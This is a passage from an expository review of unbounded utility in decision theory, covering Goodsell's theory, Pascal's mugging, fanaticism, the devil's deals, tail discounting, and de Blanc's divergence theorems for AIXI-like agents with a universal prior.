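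*Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* (MichaelStJules, 2022) suggests that an agent might protect itself by committing to a plan in advance. The post compares the agent to the stranded traveller in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, whom a driver will rescue only if the traveller is sure to pay later. The traveller benefits from being able to commit to a payment that will look pointless after the rescue. Likewise, an agent that could commit to keeping its first prize would be safe from the trader. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up, because the agent would use decision theory once, to choose the plan, and ignore it at every later choice.

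Some philosophers deny that a series of choices can be irrational if each choice was reasonable when the agent made it. If they are right, Lin has made no mistake. But Russell and Isaacs point out that the same reply would undermine an argument for Savage's original principle, which orthodox decision theorists accept. That argument says that violating the principle leads to bad sequences of choices. Russell and Isaacs also answer an objection that applies only to infinite cases. When an agent has infinitely many plans, each may be worse than another, as with Pollock's wine, so picking a bad one is no fault. But Lin has only three plans, and no other plan is sure to beat staying at home.

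Russell and Isaacs's main claim is that the reasons for the finite principle never depended on the number of possibilities being finite. Someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything they might see, and it would be strange if that made it reasonable to pay to keep the curtains shut. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the finite principle because it prevents such behaviour. It is weaker against someone who accepts the principle for other reasons, and they acknowledge that some of the standard arguments for it do not extend so easily to infinitely many possibilities.

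The countable principle still allows infinite value. Suppose Maggie finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. She chooses the option with the greater chance of the aquarium, and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle. The principle rules out an endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last. Russell and Isaacs describe the preferences that remain by giving each outcome an ordered list of bounded numbers instead of a single utility. The agent compares options by the expected value of the first entry, then by that of the second if the first are equal, and so on.

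Even so, they are not sure the principle is right. They quote an example in which Methuselah says he would prefer any nonzero chance of extra years of life to a certain dollar, as long as the number of years is large enough. These preferences seem perfectly coherent, yet they lead to the same problem as Lin's.

### Three ways out

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to deny that preferences are unbounded, but this is a claim about what an agent wants, and a proof that the preferences cause trouble doesn't show that nobody has them. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, develops an example that makes the claim hard to accept. Suppose each extra happy life adds less value, so that the total approaches a limit, and *n* lives are already very close to it. Consider two gambles on a fair coin:

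| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One person lives happily and gets an extra chocolate bar | 100*n* people are born, but only *n* survive infancy to live happily |
| No chocolate | The same person lives happily without the bar | All 100*n* people live happily |

If *n* is large enough, the other 99*n* lives add less value than the chocolate bar, so an agent with bounded utility must choose the first gamble. Goodsell finds this ridiculous, because the agent gives up an even chance of saving 99*n* lives for an even chance of a chocolate bar. A defender of bounded utility can't avoid this result by saying that the bar's value should also shrink when more people exist, because the bar goes to someone in a world with only one person.

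If an agent treats infinitely good gambles as incomparable, then once its prospects are infinitely good, it has no reason to want an extra dollar in every possible case, or to want every good outcome to become twice as likely. The problem also spreads to ordinary choices, as in Hájek and Smithson's dinner example. Christiano notes that a realistic agent with unbounded preferences should see some chance of a St Petersburg gamble in every option, so it could compare none of them. These are very serious drawbacks for an approach that escapes only the first proof. The agent could also escape the second if outcomes could be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good, though it is hard to see why value should be lopsided in this way.

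For people who want to keep unbounded preferences, Christiano originally favoured the more radical change of no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty. People face uncertain situations, not bare lists of outcomes and probabilities, and an agent could have preferences about those situations directly. G and its regrouped version might then describe two different situations, which would remove the contradiction.

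Nobody has worked out what should replace probability. One proposal from the discussion that followed represents a belief as a sequence of probability distributions, each covering finitely many outcomes, with each step adding more outcomes. An agent could then value two sequences differently even if they approached the same final distribution. Christiano asked what in the agent's state of knowledge would determine which sequence represents that state, and whether any sensible preferences over such sequences exist. Without answers, the proposal doesn't yet tell an agent how to choose.

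### Keeping the principles for finite cases

Perhaps the proofs apply principles to cases they don't cover. Every theory gives strange results for the St Petersburg gamble, so a strange result there is weak evidence against any particular theory. People found the sure-thing principle plausible by thinking about ordinary choices. If it applies without restriction, the St Petersburg gamble is better than itself, because an unplayed ticket is better than a played one whatever the played one paid. One could conclude that the principle doesn't apply to gambles that are better than all their possible results. *Utility need not be bounded* similarly revises Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility while treating St Petersburg gambles as "second-class citizens".

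Christiano's first answer was that if mixing gambles that are all better than X can produce something that isn't even as good as X, then the numbers attached to outcomes are no longer utilities in the usual sense, and the agent is no longer maximising expected utility. The second was that the problem arises well before anyone considers exotic gambles. Christiano had assumed that value is proportional to population and tried to work out how valuable it would be to speed up technological progress, and how bad it would be if a misaligned AI took over the world, but the method gave no coherent results.

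The first answer is partly a dispute about words, since someone could give up the name "utility" and keep the preferences. Whether a useful theory remains is a mathematical question, on which Goodsell has made the most progress. Goodsell drops the countable sure-thing principle but keeps Savage's finite version, completeness, transitivity and unbounded utility. The theory also includes stochastic dominance, the rule that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones always improves a gamble. Goodsell proved that these principles are consistent and published the theory in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 2024.

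The consistency proof is built on a ranking that resembles Easwaran's cut-off method, except that payoffs above a limit *t* count as *t* and payoffs below −*t* count as −*t*, instead of being dropped. One gamble ranks at least as high as another if its expected utility with these limits is at least as high for all sufficiently large *t*. This ranking satisfies all the principles except completeness, and a further construction fills in the missing comparisons. The ranking depends only on the final probabilities of the outcomes, so regrouping G does not change G's rank.

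The theory can also settle some choices that incomparability would leave open. In the dinner example, if pizza and Chinese food carry the same tiny chance of the same Pasadena gamble, the finite sure-thing principle lets the agent ignore that chance and compare the meals. If the chances differ, one meal must still rank at least as high as the other, but the principles may not determine which one.

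Goodsell's solution does not change Lin's behaviour. An agent that follows the theory can still make her wasted journey or pay to avoid information, and Goodsell suggests that this may just be another surprising consequence of reasoning about the infinite. Such an agent must also violate weak dominance, because completeness requires it to rank H against X₀, and any ranking conflicts with one of the two pairings.

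The theory also fails to guarantee expected utility maximisation for some gambles with finite expected utility. For example, a gamble that pays *n* units with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive integer *n*, has an expected utility of 2. With any limit *t*, the result is below 2, so Goodsell's method ranks the gamble below a guaranteed 2 units. Goodsell thinks this should make us doubt the rule that ranks them equal. The finite sure-thing principle justifies adding up the contributions of finitely many outcomes, but adding up infinitely many needs something like the countable principle, which the theory has given up.

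In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) shows that a few more principles can recover much of what was lost. A continuity principle restores the usual ranking whenever expected utilities are finite. Two symmetry principles imply that adding the same amount to every payoff of two gambles, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, preserves their ranking, while reversing the sign of every payoff reverses it. These principles are consistent with the rest of the theory.

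The symmetry principles give an exact value to the alternating St Petersburg gamble, which pays −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8 and so on. This gamble is equivalent to a half chance of −2 and a half chance of the whole gamble with every payoff multiplied by −2. If it were better than −½, the multiplied gamble would be worse than 1, because multiplying by −2 reverses the comparison. The original would then be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −½, a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that it can't be worse than −½, so by completeness it is worth exactly −½.

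Multiplying every payoff in this gamble by −½ gives Christiano's gamble (+1, −2, +4, −8 and so on), which is therefore worth ¼. This is midway between the 0 suggested by the first pairing and the ½ suggested by the second. So anyone who accepts Goodsell's principles must accept that a mixture of gambles each worth 0 can be worth ¼.

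## Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Every contradiction in the last section needed a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes. Unbounded utility also causes trouble in gambles with only two outcomes, both finite, so rejecting the infinite gambles would not remove every problem with it. Expected utility ranks these two-outcome gambles without difficulty, but hardly anybody would act on the ranking.

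### Pascal's mugging

In October 2007 Yudkowsky described a problem he called *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high. The stranger's number has four arrows and is far too large to write out in digits, but a very short computer program can define it.

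The short program matters because formal versions of Occam's razor, such as the universal prior, give a hypothesis a probability that halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose 1,000 bits describe a world in which the threat is real and another 40 bits specify the number of victims. The probability is then 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁰, or about 10⁻³¹³. Even 3↑↑4, which is far smaller than the stranger's number, has about 3.6 trillion digits. Multiplying it by the probability removes 313 of them, so the expected number of deaths still has about 3.6 trillion digits. If the description were twice as long, multiplying would remove 626 digits.

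Some readers objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Others replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict. Unless the two possibilities cancel exactly, the remainder, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, determines the choice. Pascal's original wager is easier to dismiss in this respect, because there are many possible gods and the infinite expected utilities of worshipping them all tie.

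Yudkowsky would not pay, writing "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars", but could not say which rule justified refusing. One candidate was to assign lower probabilities to hypotheses that require more computation. But computing lights on a painted backdrop takes less computation than computing real galaxies, so this rule would favour the backdrop. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculates expected utilities would act on the result, even though a person can laugh at the stranger.

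*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the problem as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that the bigger promise is much less believable, since he doubts the mugger has that much money. This is a good reply as long as the probability falls faster than the promise grows.

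The mugger then claims magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and values each additional happy day equally. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected 100 days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

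Pascal's mistake may have been to name a probability before he heard the promise. If his probability for a promise of *N* happy days were 1/*N*², the expected gain would be 1/*N* days, and bigger promises would be worth less. The main difficulty for proposals such as the leverage penalty is whether anyone has good grounds for believing that probabilities shrink in this way. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) is a sequel to the dialogue in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Russell asks how far that would protect him from future muggers.

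### Fanaticism

Philosophers now call the principle behind these cases "fanaticism". It holds that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger good such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the first good for certain. Expected utility theory implies fanaticism whenever utility is unbounded.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives the example of a donor with $2,000, who could certainly save one life by giving it to a malaria charity. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might let happy minds exist indefinitely in the far future. Even if the donation has only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making the difference, funding the research has the higher expected value when enough lives are at stake. But the donation will almost certainly achieve nothing, and a person the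 charity would have saved will die.

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because it seems absurd. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the objection but don't remove it, because we can't infer how much weight a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance deserves from people's error in treating 1 per cent as zero.

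Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long run of choices, but nobody lives long enough to be likely to win a one in a trillion bet. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for people who care about their own lives, but argues that moral choices are different because how well the world goes depends on the choices of many agents. If there are enough agents, some of their long shots will succeed. At one in 10¹⁰⁰ no ordinary number of agents would be enough, so the reply depends on Wilkinson's further suggestion that the universe contains infinitely many.

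### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas show what rejecting fanaticism, which they call recklessness, requires. You are dying, and you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

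| Deal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 693 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of happy life | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10⁶⁹³ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Probability | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 1 in 22,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each deal looks much better than the one before, but someone who takes all 50,000 has given up a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night.

There are only three ways to respond. A reckless agent takes every deal. A timid agent refuses at some point, and so holds that no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. An agent who gives up transitivity can say that each deal is an improvement but deny that the final ticket is better than the first. If that agent prefers the first ticket to the final one, their preferences form a cycle, and the devil can charge a small fee each time they go around it.

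If an agent is never timid, then from any starting prize there is a bigger prize at a slightly lower probability that it prefers. Repeating the step brings the probability as close to zero as we like, and by transitivity the agent prefers the last gamble to the first. This argument doesn't depend on particular numbers or on expected utility theory. Ordinary caution about risk doesn't avoid the conclusion either. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for example, a cautious agent might treat a one in a million chance as if it were one in a trillion, but a large enough prize still makes up for the difference.

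Timidity can seem reasonable when a prize is already enormous and likely. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it also affects modest, unlikely prizes. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. We change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except in 1 per cent of wins, when it saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on. After 1,000 such improvements, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may have to rank this raffle no higher than the original, in which case it must reject one of the improvements or give up transitivity.

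Timidity also makes choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. Consider two options:

| Probability | 1% | 1 in 100 trillion | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives | 0 |
| Option C | 1,000 lives + 10¹⁵ lives | 0 | 0 |

C offers an enormously larger prize than B at a tiny loss of probability, so for some figures of this kind a timid theory ranks C no higher than B. Now suppose that the 1,000 lives in the first column are in another galaxy, and the agent's choice has no effect on whether they exist. The agent then contributes a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁵ lives by choosing C, and a one in 100 trillion chance of 1,000 lives by choosing B. C therefore offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but the timid agent still does not prefer it.

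Capping utility is the most familiar way to be timid, and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) finds another problem with it. If the goodness of a world is the sum of the goodness of its lives, an agent with bounded utility will sometimes choose a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some.

Recklessness has problems besides the conflict with dominance. Beckstead and Thomas show that it leads to Pascal's Wager. A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some very long life to 100 more years for certain. The same chance of living forever is at least as good as that chance of a very long life, so the agent also prefers it to the 100 years. By the same reasoning, the agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

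### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Suppose saving 100 lives for certain is better than a one in a million chance of saving any number of lives, however large, but saving one life for certain is not. Then for some number *V*, a one in a million chance of saving *V* lives is better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying both numbers of lives by 100 reverses this ranking, although the two choices have the same structure. To avoid this, the anti-fanatic must say that even the smallest certain gain is better than a one in a million chance of any gain, however large. By the devil's reasoning, there are then two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that the tiniest gain at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical gain at the lower one.

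Another of Wilkinson's arguments uses a result by Christian Tarsney about stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose one option saves a life for certain and another has a one in 1,000 chance of saving a billion lives. Neither dominates, because the safe option is more likely to save at least one life, but only the risky option can save more than one.

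Suppose we are also uncertain about the value of everything else in the universe, measured in lives above or below some midpoint. This value has an even chance of being within 1,000 lives of the midpoint and follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. For any target level of total value, saving one life makes the difference only if everything else falls short of the target by one life or less. The risky option makes the difference if it pays off and everything else falls short by up to a billion lives.

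| Target level | −10,000 | −500 | 0 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the safe option makes the difference | 0.0003% | 0.025% | 0.032% | 0.0003% |
| Chance that the risky option makes the difference | 0.003% | 0.035% | 0.05% | 0.097% |

The risky option has a higher probability than the safe one of reaching at least any given level of total value, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. An agent who would prefer to save the one life if nothing else were uncertain must now take the long shot.

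Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) proposes stochastic dominance as the only requirement on choices between gambles. Our uncertainty about the universe is very wide, partly because nobody knows how many inhabited planets it contains. As Wilkinson reports, Tarsney argues that this uncertainty is enough for stochastic dominance to favour many long shots with probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably lower. The uncertainty has to widen as the probability shrinks. For the one in 10³¹³ threat in the mugging, it would have to spread over roughly 10³¹³ lives. If it is too narrow, dominance doesn't rank the options, and the agent may pay the mugger or refuse. This way of drawing the line is attractive because it depends on the agent's evidence instead of an arbitrary cut-off. But it leaves many gambles unranked, including some where one option seems plainly foolish.

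Wilkinson uses the result to argue against rejecting fanaticism. In his example, the background uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, whose history archaeologists know poorly. An agent who rejects fanaticism judges the long shot no better than the sure thing on its own, but must judge it better once this uncertainty is included. Years of research could remove the uncertainty, and whatever the research found, the agent would conclude that the long shot was no better after all. The agent knows this in advance and must prefer the long shot anyway.

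### Two arguments that prove too much

In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) finds that the principles behind the arguments from distant galaxies and from the Indus Valley also count against fanaticism.

The galaxy argument relies on separability, which says that adding the same distant events to two options never changes their ranking. Russell tests it with the gambles X, Y and Z of Schervish and colleagues, in which the prizes from X and Y together always total 2 more than those from two copies of Z. If the prizes are happy lives and every prize in X and Y is reduced by one life, X and Y are each worse than Z. Separability then implies that X here and Y in a distant galaxy are worse than a copy of Z in each place. But the reduced X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of Z, so they cannot be worse.

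If stochastic dominance is true and only the number of lives matters, separability must therefore fail somewhere. Beckstead and Thomas need separability only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, where it causes no contradiction. Russell objects that the reason for believing in separability, that events beyond our influence should make no difference, applies equally to the infinite gambles where it fails.

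Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument has a worse problem, which is that its premises contradict each other. It assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together make fanaticism false. The proof resembles Russell and Isaacs's case of two St Petersburg tickets, because a fanatic must accept gambles of that kind. If every prize on one ticket is slightly larger, that ticket is better by stochastic dominance. But whatever it turned out to pay, it would be no better than the other ticket, still unplayed, so the principle implies that it is no better now.

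Another argument for fanaticism uses weaker premises. If we keep the finite sure-thing principle, hold that a known background never changes a ranking, and add a few technical assumptions, then fanaticism must be true of goods or of evils. The dispute therefore depends on the same question that divided Goodsell from Russell and Isaacs. Someone who trusts these principles only in finite cases has good reason to accept fanaticism, but there is good reason to reject it if the reasons behind the principles never depended on finiteness. Russell doesn't claim to know which view is right.

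Kowalczyk argues from a rescue case in *Saving Fanaticism*. A volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue boat can try to reach only one. The small island has one inhabitant, whom the boat would certainly save. The large island has four, but the boat has only a one in three chance of getting there. Suppose the captain has lost the address book, so that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading for the small island gives each person a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. Heading for the large island gives each a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15, which is better for everyone. Finding the address book changes only who would be saved, which shouldn't matter, so the captain should head for the large island with or without it.

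The same reasoning works for any probability. If the chance of reaching the large island is one in a million, two million inhabitants are enough. Even people who ignore small probabilities in their own lives should agree, because each person is choosing between a smaller and a larger chance of the same rescue. The argument is therefore harder to dismiss than the devil's deals, although it covers only rescues.

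It also fails with infinitely many people. In one example, an endless row of people is in danger. The first rescue plan saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The second plan has the same chance of saving each number of people, but it saves only the second person, or only the next two, or only the four after those, and so on. Yet everyone has a better chance under the first plan. The second person, for instance, has a 2/3 chance instead of 1/3.

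Kowalczyk also explains why a fanatic might reasonably hesitate. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives on average. If the expert's estimate could be off by even one in 100 quadrillion, the true average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, so the donor cannot tell whether the gamble is better than saving one life for certain. This explains hesitation when the two options are close in expected value, but a mugger can always promise a larger payoff.

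### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct response is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and Monton and Nicholas Smith have recently defended versions of it. Smith argues, in part, that real agents cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes of probability zero should tolerate a small error. Wilkinson replies that if every rule must tolerate a small error, the rule with the threshold must too, so the threshold can double, triple and keep rising until the agent may ignore every outcome.

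The simplest version also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000 and a town faces a one in 1,000 risk of a flood this year that would cost 5,000 units. A barrier that costs 1 unit would prevent it. The expected loss is 5 units, so the town should build the barrier. But if the town treats a flood on each day of the year as a separate outcome, each of the 365 outcomes has a probability of one in 365,000. These all fall below the threshold, so the town ignores them and doesn't build the barrier.

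Using the ignored outcomes to break ties doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one gamble pays 10 units if a coin lands heads. Another pays the same 10 units on heads plus a small bonus, set by drawing one of 20,000 tickets that each carry a different bonus. The second gamble is never worse. But each of its winning outcomes has a probability of one in 40,000, so the rule ignores them all. It values the second gamble at 0 and the first at 5, so there is no tie to break. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* considers ignoring improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, and finds that some versions of this lead to circular preferences.

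A better version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the town would ignore a tenth of its flood risk, whatever calendar it used. The remaining expected loss is about 4.5 units, so the town would still build the barrier. Someone following the rule would also reject the mugger's offer, because the promised payoff lies entirely in the ignored part. Tail discounting need not make people indifferent to every catastrophe, and the *Summary* of Kosonen's far-future paper discusses how people who discount small probabilities can still care about the distant future.

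But if an agent ignores probabilities below one in 100,000, a large enough prize with a probability just above that threshold can still justify giving up any certain good, which is hardly less fanatical. A prize with a probability just below the threshold matters only for breaking ties, however large it is, so a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives can rank below a chance of creating one life that is only a trillionth of a per cent more probable. Lowering the threshold would produce the same discontinuity at a lower probability.

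Tarsney has also questioned whether the standard anti-fanatical theories avoid fanaticism. The *Summary* of *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a problem for capped utility when the universe is very likely to be very good. Suppose utility cannot exceed 1, extinction has utility 0, and every other outcome already has utility 0.999999. Improving all of those other outcomes, by however much, adds less than 0.000001. Lowering the probability of extinction by two in a million adds about twice that, so the agent prefers a tiny change in probability to a vast improvement that is almost certain. Letting some outcomes reach the cap comes closer to avoiding this, but it implies either that there is a best possible outcome or that making things better in every possible case can fail to make a gamble better. Tarsney finds both implications highly implausible.

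## An AI that weighs every computable hypothesis

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a single threat, which a person can dismiss. The problem is harder for an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, because some of those hypotheses describe enormous payoffs whether or not anybody has promised them. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that if such an agent has a computable utility function with no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every untried action is infinite or undefined.

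### The universal prior and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964 as a starting point for predicting any sequence of data. Imagine tossing a coin to produce a string of 0s and 1s and running the string as a program on a general-purpose computer. The prior probability of a sequence *x* is the chance that the computer's output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = the sum of 2 to the power −(length of *p*), over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

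Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so simple explanations start out much more probable. As data arrive, the agent discards every program whose output disagrees with them, and the other programs keep their relative weights. After 0101010101, both "repeat 01 forever" and "print 01 five times, then print 0s forever" remain, but the second takes more bits to write and so has less weight.

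The method learns quickly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a bound on how many more errors it makes than a predictor that knows the true process from the start. If that predictor makes *E* errors, the number of extra errors the method makes grows no faster than the square root of *E*.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. In each cycle AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. A hypothesis is now a program that takes in the agent's actions and produces percepts, possibly with some randomness. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted mixture of all these possible environments:

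ξ = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + w₃ν₃ + …

Each ν is an environment, and its weight depends on the length of its shortest description in the same way. To choose an action, AIXI considers every percept that might follow, every action it could take after that, and so on. It assumes it will act as well as possible at each later step, averages over the percepts using ξ, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

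No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that, in its usual form, no program can converge on AIXI's choices even if it keeps improving its answer forever, partly because it is hard to tell whether two actions are exactly tied. Such a program can approximate a version that chooses a nearly optimal action. AIXI remains a common theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and tasks. But AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes results showing that a badly chosen universal prior can lock AIXI into a fixed way of acting, even when a better one exists, as long as the fixed one yields reasonably high reward.

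The expected utility of standard AIXI is always finite. Leike and Hutter assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that AIXI discounts later rewards, using weights with a finite sum. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the discounted total cannot exceed 1 in any environment, so its expected value can't either. Both assumptions are necessary, because without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity, and without a limit on rewards, a single reward could be arbitrarily large. AIXI's utility function is therefore bounded, and its success with that function doesn't show that the same beliefs would work with an unbounded one.

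### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc's 2007 model has no sequence of steps. The environment is an unknown function that turns each natural number, standing for an action, into another natural number, standing for an outcome. The agent has tried finitely many actions and recorded what happened. For an untried action *k*, it adds up the following over every hypothesis *f*:

EU(*k*) = the sum of p(*f*) × U(*f*(*k*))

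The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every computable function that fits the recorded outcomes has a probability above zero.
- A program can calculate a positive lower limit on each hypothesis's probability from its number in a standard list of programs. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The utility function is at least as large in absolute value as some unbounded computable function. Every unbounded computable utility function meets this condition.

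The universal prior meets the first two conditions because a program's length gives a lower bound on its probability, and anyone can measure the length without running the program.

For this prior, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* illustrates the problem with a program that stores everything the agent has seen so far, then simulates a long, happy human life *m*↑↑↑*m* times, in Knuth's arrow notation. Writing down *m* takes about log₂*m* bits, and the rest of the program takes *C* bits whatever *m* is, so the program's prior probability is about 1/*m* times the constant 2^(−*C*). If each life adds one unit of utility, the program for *m* = 3 yields 3↑↑↑3 units. Even if the agent's past takes a trillion bits to store, multiplying by the probability still leaves an enormous number. Larger values of *m* contribute even more, so the expected-utility sum has no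 finite value.

Penalising long programs more heavily does not avoid de Blanc's result if a program can calculate the penalty, because his proof uses a function that outgrows all such penalties. If all programs are numbered, this function, B(*j*), is the largest output that any program up to number *j* gives on input *k*, ignoring programs that never finish. B is similar to the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how much programs of a given size can do before they halt.

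Suppose some computable function F were always larger than B. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so some program, say number *n*, outputs F(*n*). B(*n*) is at least as large as that output, which contradicts the assumption. If B were larger than F in only finitely many places, adding a large enough constant to F would make it always larger than B, leading to the same contradiction. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

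De Blanc then turns each program *n* into a hypothesis about the environment, which works as follows:

1. For an action the agent has already tried, return the recorded outcome, so that the hypothesis fits the data.
2. For any other action, run program *n* on input *k* and wait for its output, *N*.
3. Search through the outcomes until one has a utility of at least *N* in absolute value, and return that outcome. If program *n* finishes, the search will too, because utility is unbounded.

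A computer can carry out this conversion, so it can also calculate a number q(*j*) such that every hypothesis made from a program up to number *j* has a probability of at least 1/q(*j*). Because q is computable, B(*j*) exceeds q(*j*) for infinitely many values of *j*. For each such *j*, the program that produced B(*j*) yields a hypothesis with a utility of at least B(*j*) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(*j*), so their product is at least 1 in absolute value. A series with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

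A bounded utility function always has a finite expected value, so de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. If the function is unbounded, the agent can still rank actions it has already tried, since it knows their outcomes in this model, but it cannot evaluate new ones.

Colyvan's method of comparing gambles by their differences doesn't help. De Blanc's hypotheses give every untried action the same outcome, so they cancel out in a comparison of two such actions. But one can easily change the construction so that action *k* has the enormous outcome and every other untried action has an ordinary one. The sum of the differences then also fails to converge.

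### Repeated interaction

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), written in association with the Singularity Institute, extends the theorem to an agent that, like AIXI, acts and receives percepts in an endless series of cycles. Utility now depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts, and the agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action after any history.

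The theorem applies if a program can compute, from the beginnings of some sequences, a minimum utility that holds whatever comes later, and if these minimums have no upper limit. For example, suppose each percept is 0 or 1, and utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever comes. After 11110, the utility is certain to be 4, and a longer run of 1s followed by a 0 can guarantee any larger whole number.

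The proof uses environments that ignore what the agent does. Each one reproduces the percepts so far and then continues with a sequence whose guaranteed utility grows as fast as B. Every policy does equally well in such an environment, so every policy's expected utility contains infinitely many terms of at least 1. Gathering evidence doesn't remove these terms, because these environments give every past percept probability 1, so observing those percepts never makes the environments less probable. If utility is unbounded above in this sense, every policy's expected utility is +∞ or undefined. If utility is unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is −∞ or undefined, and if utility is unbounded in both directions, it is always undefined.

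A harsher penalty on long programs helps little. The theorem still applies to de Blanc's example prior, which gives program number *i* a weight of 2 to the power −*i*. The millionth program takes about 20 bits to write down, so the universal prior would give it a weight of roughly one in a million. In de Blanc's example, its weight is one divided by a number with about 300,000 digits.

However, the utility function must be one that a program can track. De Blanc mentions an exception in which the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, which no program can calculate in general. The millionth environment can produce only about 20 units of utility, plus a fixed amount for describing the agent's policy. With de Blanc's example prior, every policy therefore has a finite expected utility even though utility is unbounded.

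In the paper's abstract, de Blanc acknowledges "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption". It appears to be that utility depends only on the agent's percepts, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. The theorem does not cover an agent that cares about the world beyond its percepts, though de Blanc thought it might be possible to extend the argument.

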